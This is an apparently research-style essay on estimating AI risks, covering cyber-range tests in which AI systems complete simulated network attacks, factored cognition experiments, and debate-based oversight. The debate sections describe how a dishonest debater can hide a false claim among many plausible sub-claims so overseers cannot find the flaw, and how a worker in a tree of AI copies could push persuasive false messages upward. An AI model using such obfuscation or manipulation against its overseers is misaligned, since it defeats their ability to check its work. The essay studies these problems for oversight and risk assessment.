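A fair trial needs totals that somebody can check within about a year. Experts could forecast how often an AI system will complete a simulated attack, how much AI will help novices in an uplift study, or how much insurers will pay out for ransomware. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions about uplift studies in advance. One of their models predicts that, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal files. They expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice, although it would be hard to prove AI caused it.

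The researchers running the trial would assign experts at random to one of four groups, and give all of them the same evidence, definitions and time:

| Group | What each expert answers | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | The total, with written reasons | The experts' totals |
| Parts only | Every sub-question | The model |
| Parts, then total | Every sub-question, then the total | The experts' totals |
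| Separate specialists | One sub-question from their own field | The model |

Comparing "total only" with "parts only" would test the central disagreement. If "parts, then total" did best, that would support Roger's idea of using narrow answers to inform a judgement. The "separate specialists" group would show how dividing the work helps or hurts, which neither side has addressed.

The trial would need many questions as well as many experts, because one surprising event can make everybody wrong on the same question. If one method is closer to the truth on 65% of questions, the researchers would need about 90 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At SaferAI's price of $10,000 per scenario, 90 questions would cost $900,000, but the trial could cost less because it needs only one capability level instead of five and could use simpler scenarios.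 Even a clear result would leave some doubt about catastrophes, since the method that is better at forecasting insurance claims may not be better at forecasting events that have never happened.

### Testing the whole chain at once

Measurement may be able to replace much of the guesswork in estimating the chance that an attack succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI systems attack them from start to finish. It does this because even very hard single tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many computers.

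One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Multiplying estimates for each step would have been a very hard way to reach that 30% rate. An average chance of 96% per step gives a total of about 30%, but an average of 90% gives only 3%, and few experts could reliably tell a 96% chance from a 90% one. Simple multiplication also ignores that an AI system that fails at a step can try again or take another route. Testing on the whole range can still give some of the detail that SaferAI wants from splitting, because it shows where attacks stop. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average.

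Later in 2026, AISI built a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for the AI system to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the company's two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help.

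| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. Its earlier forecasts had also been too low. AISI tracks the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the second estimate too. Over the 14 months from October 2025 to December 2026, the length would grow by a factor of 3.4 at the first rate and about 8 at the second.

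SaferAI's figures for "current" AI date from the start of that period. They assume a system that performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, and a version of OpenAI's o3, which solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The simulated experts repeatedly wrote, when considering attacks on large infrastructure sites, that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was navigating a hardened network on its own and, as Constantin reports, building and repairing its own tools.

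An assessor can raise the capability level in SaferAI's model without asking the experts again, but only up to a system that solves every task in the two benchmarks. The model cannot distinguish between systems beyond that point. SaferAI's researchers say they are working on adding cyber ranges and other evidence, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also welcomed the move towards such tests.

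An attack on a real company could still fail, even though all 12 attempts on the test network succeeded. Even for the test network, 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because nobody was defending the network, the test provides little evidence of how often a security team would notice and stop the attack.

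A range therefore replaces only some of the sub-questions. Suppose an AI system always completes an attack once it has some access to a network. If attackers get that access on 10% of attempts, and security teams stop 80% of the attacks that follow, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The assessor still needs estimates of the 10% and the 80%, the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the damage.

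The cost of a run also affects how many attempts an attacker can make. In SaferAI's models, extra attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor to the change in risk, partly because the simulated experts thought that attackers would lack the infrastructure to make many more. If a complete attack costs $168 in computing and needs no human labour, that assumption needs checking, and so does the choice of scenarios. All nine scenarios have human attackers, and SaferAI expected AI agents attacking by themselves to matter little within the year.

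## Can people or AI systems solve a problem when each sees only a part?

SaferAI's experts answered every question in their scenario, so they could apply what they learned from one question to the next. Some AI safety researchers have studied the opposite arrangement, called factored cognition, in which each worker gets one small piece of a problem and sees little of the rest. They aim to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for any person to check, not to estimate risks. But their experiments are the most direct evidence on what happens when an assessor splits the information as well as the question.

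### Why a part might be easier to judge than the whole

Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a company's software, and nobody at the company can review all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person might still judge it. A second AI system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

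Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building this kind of help into training through a method called amplification. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano, explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). A developer first trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger question and passes the pieces to the model. The developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and repeats the process. Each round adds a level to an imaginary tree of workers. If every worker can ask two sub-questions, the bottom level has 1,024 workers after ten rounds. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because each new model learns to give the answer the tree would have given.

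Splitting a question among specialists works only if people with little time and little context can together solve hard problems. In 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, described a way to test this. Each worker gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes, and can either answer it or write sub-questions for other people. The workers communicate only through these questions and answers. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex problems this way, by splitting them into pieces that someone can solve without knowing what they are for.

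Stuhlmüller expected some problems to be especially hard to split, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A worker with 15 minutes who has never opened the book would lack the ideas built up over the earlier chapters, which the exercise relies on.

### A small tree of questions

In a 2023 study, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, use the example of whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A language model splits this into three sub-questions:

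1. What type of animal is Scooby-Doo? (A Great Dane.)
2. How big is an average Great Dane? (32 to 36 inches tall, and 120 to 200 pounds.)
3. How big is an average kangaroo pouch? (About 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide.)

Separate copies of the model answer the three narrow questions. The copy that answers the second isn't told that the original question is about a cartoon, and the copy that answers the third isn't told that it involves a dog. A final copy is given the original question and the three answers, and concludes that Scooby-Doo would not fit. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check each answer separately.

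The tree depends on whoever writes the sub-questions. A worker who knew the purpose of the third question might have mentioned that kangaroo pouches stretch. The stretching makes no difference for a Great Dane, but it might for a smaller dog.

### Programming in relay

Ought's first large experiment with people divided the work by time. From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, as Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player had ten minutes to read the puzzle and the previous players' notes and code, and to add something useful before the next player took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

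The players solved four of the 40 puzzles. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each, or 48 hours in total, and only 25 puzzles had more than five players, so some attempts may have ended too early. But more time did not always help. The 41 players in the longest chain made a lot of progress on their puzzle but never noticed a mistake in a single line of the code, because ten minutes was too short for any of them to understand the program well enough to find it.

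One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and needing the full ten minutes to read them. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The hypothesis predicts this, but someone first has to understand the puzzle well enough to find such a task.

Goldhaber and Evans did not run a controlled comparison, so they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. The relay was also an imperfect test of factored cognition, because every player could see the original puzzle and all the earlier work, even though they lacked the time to take it in.

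### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought turned from solving problems to judging other people's answers, which is closer to what an overseer of AI would do. One test (Ought, 2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with a few narrower claims, and supported each of those with quotations. Another expert added quotations as counterevidence.

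Each judge assessed a single step, such as whether some quotations supported one narrow claim, and gave a probability without seeing the review. At least four people judged each step. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step in its argument passed. The table compares this method with two simpler versions.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
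| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only steps could therefore catch some bad arguments. But the 69% depended on cutoffs for passing a step that Ought chose after seeing the results, and on a rule that relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, not much better than the 51% that rejecting every claim would have given. The arguments had only one to five steps, yet judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely about whether it was valid.

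Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted under one of these rules. In eight, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The supporting points established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

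Other false claims got through because the context that refuted them was spread over the whole review. One reviewer called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Remarks elsewhere in the review together implied that they were adults, but no short quotation was enough to show it.

No judge in the test saw a whole argument at once, so the test did not measure how much accuracy was lost by separating the steps. Ought's best rule for combining the steps was demanding. It accepted 42% of true claims, and the arguments averaged about four steps, so a valid step passed roughly 81% of the time. If the arguments had 20 steps, judges would have to pass about 96% of valid steps for the rule to accept as many true claims. Ought hoped that longer arguments would have simpler steps, which judges would get right more often. It planned to test arguments five levels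 deep but does not seem to have published any results.

### Was the idea wrong, or were the trees too small?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the relay's failure. He argued that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce, and so are people who can coordinate the work. For example, when a business owner needs a contract, the owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually end up with a better contract. Wentworth noted that the problem persists even though people have had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries. The workshop participants whom Jackson and colleagues consulted similarly said that a meaningful estimate of AI risk requires knowledge of both the hazard and AI.

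Defenders of factored cognition reply that Ought's trees were far too small to test it. They say nobody expected a few people with ten minutes each to solve hard problems. One defender had predicted, before anyone played the relay, that solving one of the harder puzzles that way would take more than 50 times as long as solving it alone. The proposal was always to use enormous trees in which AI systems do most of the work. Unlike employees, copies of one model have no departmental rivalries, and once developers have found a good way to divide tasks, every copy can use it.

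Wentworth answers that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, so there is no reason to expect a huge one to do better. In an exchange about the essay, Wentworth also described how size could do harm. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to read. More persuasive messages travel further up, whether or not they are true.

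The experiments do not refute the hypothesis, as its defenders say, but if only an enormous tree of AI systems could test it, the experiments with people hardly support it either. The two sides are also arguing about a much stronger claim than a risk assessor needs. Factored cognition has to work for nearly every problem to serve as a general way of supervising AI, since one piece that nobody can split could ruin the whole answer. An assessor only has to know whether it works for the question at hand.

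### Separate contexts for language models

Researchers can measure how much isolation hurts performance in language models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave a model of the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of reasoning. The model could write out its reasoning in one go, write and answer sub-questions in one continuous text, or answer each sub-question in a separate context, as in the Scooby-Doo example.

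They also measured faithfulness, meaning whether the answer actually comes from the written reasoning. If it does, inserting a mistake into the reasoning should often change the answer. A misleading hint in the question, such as a user suggesting the wrong option, should have little effect on the answer unless the reasoning mentions it.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Accuracy lost to misleading hints |
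|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in one go | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Splitting the question barely reduced accuracy, but splitting the information as well reduced it by about four points. Splitting the information also gave much better protection against misleading hints, because a copy that never sees a hint cannot follow it. Splitting the question alone gave no such protection. For an assessor, this protection is a better reason than convenience to keep specialists separate, because a specialist who does not know what total the assessor expects cannot adjust an answer to fit it.

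The model is very old now, and the questions were short and factual. More recent studies suggest that dividing the work doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It usually improved forecasts slightly in the 2026 tests by Bosse and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, although some models in these tests saw more than their own part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired two models to write insecure code, and the pair did far better than either model alone. These studies provide little evidence about problems that need many levels of splitting.

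### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Checking the parts may not reveal that the whole is wrong, even if every worker is competent. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing a method called debate, in which two debaters defend different answers to a question. They break their arguments into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and break that down in turn until they reach a claim simple enough for a judge to decide. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

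When people debated physics problems this way, dishonest debaters found a way to defend false claims without their opponents being able to locate the error. To defend a false claim, F, a debater picks a related claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. At least one of these two claims must be wrong, because together they would prove F. But an opponent who is unsure about A can't tell which. The debater then defends each of the two claims in the same way.

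In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, exactly one of the small claims is false, however often the debater repeats the trick. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument of the same length, and the judge has no easy way to tell whether the objection is true.

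Even capable debaters can face this problem. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could argue that the number has none by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range is empty. The opponent would know that this was false but couldn't identify the false claim without factoring the number, and nobody has a practical way to factor a large enough number. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this argument because it looks so odd, but the dishonest physics arguments did not look odd.

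They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to hold despite several mistakes, and that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither. Experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Amplification has the same weakness: a tree of questions may include some that the workers can't answer, and an overseer may have to unpack the whole tree to find out whether it does.

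A long safety case could have this problem even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose it rests on 1,000 claims, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true. A reviewer who examines any one of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

### Letting the sceptic answer with probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the sceptic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely these are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a small claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim. The prover earns a reward if it is right about the direction of the error. A human judges the last small claim.

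Suppose an argument has ten parts and one is false, but neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks a part, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error is about one point. The rewards are tiny, so hiding a flaw where nobody can find it is no longer worthwhile.

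The drawback is that the estimator can cast doubt on a good argument in the same way. The method therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then for some fairly small number ρ:

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold however the errors are related, including when they share a cause. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and so most do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% doubt about each claim could mean a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

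An honest prover can win if the argument is stable and the prover can answer its parts correctly. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can win on average, even if the argument is unstable, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. The guarantee for the estimator is practical only when the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because the estimator's workload includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

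The method rejects a true claim if the only available arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when the claim is that an AI system is safe to release, but it would be less reassuring if the claim were that the system is dangerous.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler version. The sceptic either shows that an argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts, in which case the prover loses, or picks a part to examine by a prescribed random method. If the majority claim is false, a sceptic who picks one of the 66 supporting studies at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the argument goes three levels deep and is equally stable at each level, the chance of reaching a flaw is at least one in 64. About 190 runs would then find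 a flaw 95% of the time, while checking everything would mean examining 99³ small claims, or nearly a million.

This version also gives a guarantee for each question, while the earlier one gives only an average over many questions. But Li and colleagues proved that this version cannot be improved much. If a method can use only human judges' answers, and not how they reach them, the work of checking must grow with the argument's sensitivity.

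So far, all of these results are mathematical. Li and colleagues list debate experiments with real language models as inspired by the theory, but those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, before prover-estimator debate existed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, lists as an open problem whether debates between real models need as few human judgements as its theory predicts.

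### Why a proof can be checked in pieces

Nobody needs to understand a mathematical proof as a whole if a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that allows this kind of checking. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

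Lean checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the basic rules of mathematics. This check doesn't depend on what the step is for. Because Lean checks every step, it catches a false one even among millions of true ones, whereas a debate judge who looks at only a few steps can miss it. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is very short compared with the proof.

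Reliability matters as much as completeness. A human reviewer who misjudged one line in a million would still make about 17 mistakes in a proof of this length. Even experts' proofs on paper can be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues notes that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

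### What a risk assessment lacks

Lean could verify that the four numbers in the ransomware example multiply to $100 million, but not that any of the numbers is right. Mathematicians have agreed to accept the premises of a proof, but a risk estimate starts from guesses or imperfect measurements, and any errors in them carry through to the total even when every step is correct.

A risk assessment also has no complete list of cases. Mathematicians who divide a proof into cases must prove that the cases cover every possibility, and Lean checks that too. Nobody can prove that deceptive emails, stolen passwords and the other routes on an assessor's list are the only ways into a network. Ought's judges were bad at noticing missing evidence even in arguments with a handful of steps, and a specialist who sees only one route is even less likely to notice that another is missing.

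Many sub-questions also have no automatic check. The relay players learned at once from Project Euler whether their answer was right, and they still failed most of the time. If a specialist says an AI system gives an attacker a 10% chance of completing some step, no program can confirm that. For the rarest and worst events, there may never be evidence to test an estimate against.

Assessors can still borrow the idea of stability by asking how wrong the sub-answers would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose four sub-answers are multiplied to estimate that AI-assisted ransomware will do $100 million of damage a year. If the conclusion is that damage will be less than $110 million, an error of just over 10% in one sub-answer could make this false. The conclusion that damage will be less than $1 billion is much more stable, because all four sub-answers would have to be too low by a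 factor of about 1.8, or one of them by a factor of ten. But four errors of that size are quite possible if the same mistaken belief about AI influenced all four sub-answers.

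## Who can be given the whole to look at?

An assessor can keep the narrow questions and make an integrator responsible for issues that fall between them. Nuclear regulators have used panels and teams of integrators for this. Modellers can also add links between the parts, and a separate check on the total may catch what those links miss. These measures take extra work, and researchers have seldom tested whether they make the total more accurate.

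### Panels that could redraw their question

In the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated its 1975 Reactor Safety Study by assessing five American plants. The new study, NUREG-1150, estimated the uncertainty in its results, because critics had found the old study's treatment of uncertainty inadequate. Where data were poor, it relied on panels of experts, each covering one part of an accident. For example, one panel dealt with events inside the reactor vessel as the core melts, and another with the strength of the surrounding containment building.

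*Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) describes how the reactor vessel panel worked. Its nine members had half a day's training in estimating probabilities. The project's staff then presented each issue with a suggested way of breaking it down, usually without numbers, to avoid biasing the experts. The experts had two or three months to study the issues, and could change the breakdown or write their own. They met again to compare their analyses, then gave their estimates in sessions of about two hours, normally one expert at a time. A specialist in probability and an engineer who knew the risk model questioned them about their reasons. The staff then combined the answers, giving every expert equal weight.

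The experts could redraw the questions, so one of them added a link between two issues that the staff's list did not show. Three experts estimated the chance that hot steam would burst a large pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel. One of them thought this depended on how much of the zirconium around the fuel had oxidised, which was part of another issue on the panel's list. In that expert's answers, the correlation between the two issues was 0.43.

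The link almost disappeared when the staff combined the three experts' answers (the correlation fell to 0.06), because the other two experts had not tied their estimates to oxidation. That result is fair if those two had considered the link and rejected it. But one of them had also mentioned an effect of hydrogen, which the oxidation produces, without including it in the estimate. An integrator could have asked both about the link before averaging.

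The experts' freedom was also limited because their answers had to fit the project's computer model. The staff merged cases when an expert had distinguished too many. If an expert had not covered a case, the staff sometimes used the average of the others' answers, although they recognised that this made the uncertainty look smaller.

### Integrators for earthquake hazard

The NRC has since given integrators a more formal role in estimating how strongly earthquakes may shake a nuclear plant. In the 1980s, two large studies gave different results for the same plants in the eastern United States. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, recount that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) traced the difference to how each study had questioned its experts and combined their answers. The committee's own procedure,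 published in 1997, depends on interaction among experts, whereas conventional elicitation emphasises keeping them independent.

An earthquake study has two main parts. One describes where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how large they are. The other describes how much they shake the ground at the plant. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), a team of integrators normally works on each part. An overall integrator coordinates the two teams and pays particular attention to where their work meets, for instance by making sure both measure an earthquake's size the same way.

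Each team first collects its field's existing data and models and questions the people who support competing models. It then builds its own model to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning a best estimate, the limits of what a competent expert could defend, and the weight of opinion in between. Team members must judge all models impartially, including any they developed. They can leave a model out if they explain why in writing, but they shouldn't give a tiny weight to a model they consider indefensible just to appear inclusive.

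A separate review panel follows the project from the plan to the final report. It checks whether the integrators considered the relevant evidence and justified their choices, not whether the panel would have made the same choices.

All four levels of the procedure require defined roles, evaluation, integration, documentation and independent review. Levels 1 and 2 involve fewer people and less interaction. Time and cost increase most at Level 3, which adds formal workshops on the data, the competing models and the team's preliminary results. At Level 4, several experts or teams each make their own assessments, and a facilitator challenges them and combines the results. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring to a regulator. Both need a project manager who spends at least half their working time on the project, and integrators who stay until it ends.

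In its manual, the NRC suggests showing early results only as ratios to a base case, a precaution that would take an AI assessor almost no effort. Integrators need to know early which inputs matter most, but if they also see the total, they may steer their answers towards a figure they expect or want. In the ransomware example, an assessor could tell specialists that doubling the chance of success doubles the damage, without mentioning the $100 million.

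The procedure has been popular with regulators. After the Fukushima accident, American nuclear plants used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazard, and other projects have used the procedure in Canada, Japan, South Africa, Spain and Switzerland. This popularity is evidence that people accept the results, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Hanks and colleagues noted in 2009 that the guidelines contain no measure of whether a study has reached its goal. The 2018 manual also states that no quantitative test exists, and it relies on the review panel to confirm that the integrators followed the process. A study could therefore pass review even if it was badly wrong, if the whole field shared the mistake.

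A National Academies panel reviewed the original procedure and concluded that not every earthquake study needs the full version. The same is probably true of AI risk assessments. An assessor with a few weeks could still appoint one integrator, have a reviewer sit in from the start, and require written reasons for leaving out a model.

### Adding a shared cause and an unlisted route

An integrator who finds a link between two parts has to include it in the calculation. If the link is a shared cause, the simplest method is to add a parent variable, a quantity that several others depend on. In the ransomware example, this could be the capability of the AI systems that criminals can get. Suppose they are equally likely to get a weaker or a stronger system.

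| | Weaker system | Stronger system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Attempts by each | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Yearly damage** | **$15 million** | **$315 million** | **$165 million** |

The average of each input is the same as in the original example, but the expected damage rises from $100 million to $165 million because the high values now occur together. The assessor needs eight numbers instead of four, and one of them, the chance of the stronger system, has a very large effect. The expected damage is $105 million if that chance is 30% instead of 50%, and $225 million if it is 70%. The parent variable puts much of the uncertainty into one visible question, but somebody still has to answer that question. The parent variable also leaves out any other shared cause, such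 as a police operation that removes the most skilled attackers.

The leak term covers routes that nobody listed, and SaferAI's models set it to zero. Suppose instead that unlisted routes, independently of the listed ones, give an attempt a 0.2% chance of success with the weaker system and a 0.8% chance with the stronger one. The overall chances of success become about 1.2% and 3.8%, and the expected damage rises to about $207 million. The total has now doubled, and the assessor needs ten numbers.

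The leak is the hardest of these to estimate, since it covers whatever the specialists have not thought of. An assessor could estimate it roughly from past attacks, by taking a list of routes written two years ago and counting how many successful attacks since then used a route not on it. If 10 out of 100 did, the other 90 used listed routes, so the leak should add about a ninth to the chance of success from the listed routes. This estimate would be too low if new AI systems open up routes faster than before.

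### Joining separate distributions with a copula

Sometimes the integrator knows that two quantities tend to be high together but can't name the cause. A copula is a function that links their distributions without changing either one. If F1 and F2 give the probability that each quantity is below some value, the probability that both are is:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F1(x), F2(y))

C is the copula. In a simulation, the computer draws two percentiles that tend to be high or low together, such as the 90th and the 80th. It then looks up the 90th percentile of one specialist's distribution for the number of attackers and the 80th percentile of another's for the chance of success. This suits divided work because neither specialist has to know anything about the other's subject.

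Touzet and colleagues list copulas, which model dependence between variables, among the methods for AI risk models. This dependence can change the total substantially. Suppose the number of attackers and the chance of success each have a typical error of a factor of 2.5, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors then raises the average of the product by about 52%, so expected damage of $100 million becomes $152 million.

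The integrator has to choose both the correlation and the form of the copula, and the form matters most in the worst years. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and one quantity is in its top 1%. With a Gaussian copula, the usual choice, the other quantity has about a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too. With a Student t copula with three degrees of freedom, a common alternative, the chance is about 33%. Choosing between them takes data on extreme years, which AI assessors don't have. If the integrator can name a parent variable, such as AI capability, using it is usually better, because specialists can argue about it more easily than about a correlation.

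### Looking for unsafe interactions

These remedies help only once somebody has noticed that parts are linked. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed, is a way to look for links. Instead of asking which parts could fail, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to the controller. For every action a controller can take, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if:

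1. the controller doesn't take the action;
2. the controller takes it in the wrong circumstances;
3. the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
4. the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. The backup system, for example, replaces old copies every night, so it destroys the good copies after an attacker has quietly locked the files. Replacing a copy is a control action, and it is unsafe if the new version is unreadable. The analyst would see from the diagram that the system gets no information about whether the files can still be opened, even if neither the backup specialist nor the network specialist suspected a fault.

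Published comparisons partly support using STPA. In a 2015 experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse safety-critical software with STPA, fault trees and a method that lists the ways each component can fail. STPA covered a wider variety of safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. In 2019, however, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied STPA and the component-failure method to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. STPA may therefore be worth adding to the older methods, but it does not clearly replace them.

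Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025, using a published sketch of a safety case for an AI system that might work against its developer. Mylius concluded that the method can find causes a less structured analysis may miss. This was one analyst's exercise on a hypothetical case, so it does not show how many real dangers the method would find.

STPA produces no probabilities. An assessor would use it before estimating anything, to find missing sub-questions. For ransomware, one such question might be how often backups overwrite good files before the victim notices the attack. Someone has to draw the diagram for the whole system, though, so STPA is more useful to the integrator than to separate specialists.

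### Comparing several totals

The easiest way to check the total is to get a separate direct estimate from someone who has not seen the calculation. Building several models takes more work but shows more about where the total comes from. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that the field should expect to need more than one model, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether a risk has crossed a limit may want cautious, high estimates, while someone choosing between protective measures mainly needs to know which would reduce the damage most.

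Models that give different totals may still rank the possible measures in the same order. In the ransomware example, one way of splitting the question gave a damage estimate of $100 million and another gave $250 million. In both, halving the share of firms without a usable backup would halve the damage, while halving the success rate of deceptive emails would reduce it by less, because some attackers would still get in with stolen passwords. A government choosing between the two measures could have some confidence in the ranking without knowing which total is right.

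Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. A common method weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Weather forecasters can use it because they see new outcomes every day, but there are none for catastrophic AI risks, so the weights would be judgements too. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence if they use the same experts or benchmarks, so the integrator should find out what the models share before treating them as separate checks.

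### Asking which answers would change the total

Conditional trees start with the overall risk and break it into narrower questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible earlier events that would change that estimate a lot. They turned the answers into 75 questions that could eventually be resolved. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

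A question is informative if people expect the answer to change their estimate, so both the size of the change and its probability matter. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that ransomware damage will exceed $200 million, and is considering two sub-questions:

| | Chance of "yes" | Estimate if "yes" | Estimate if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems run whole attacks unaided? | 50% | 32% | 8% | 12 points |
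| Will the government ban ransom payments? | 5% | 1% | 21% | 1.9 points |

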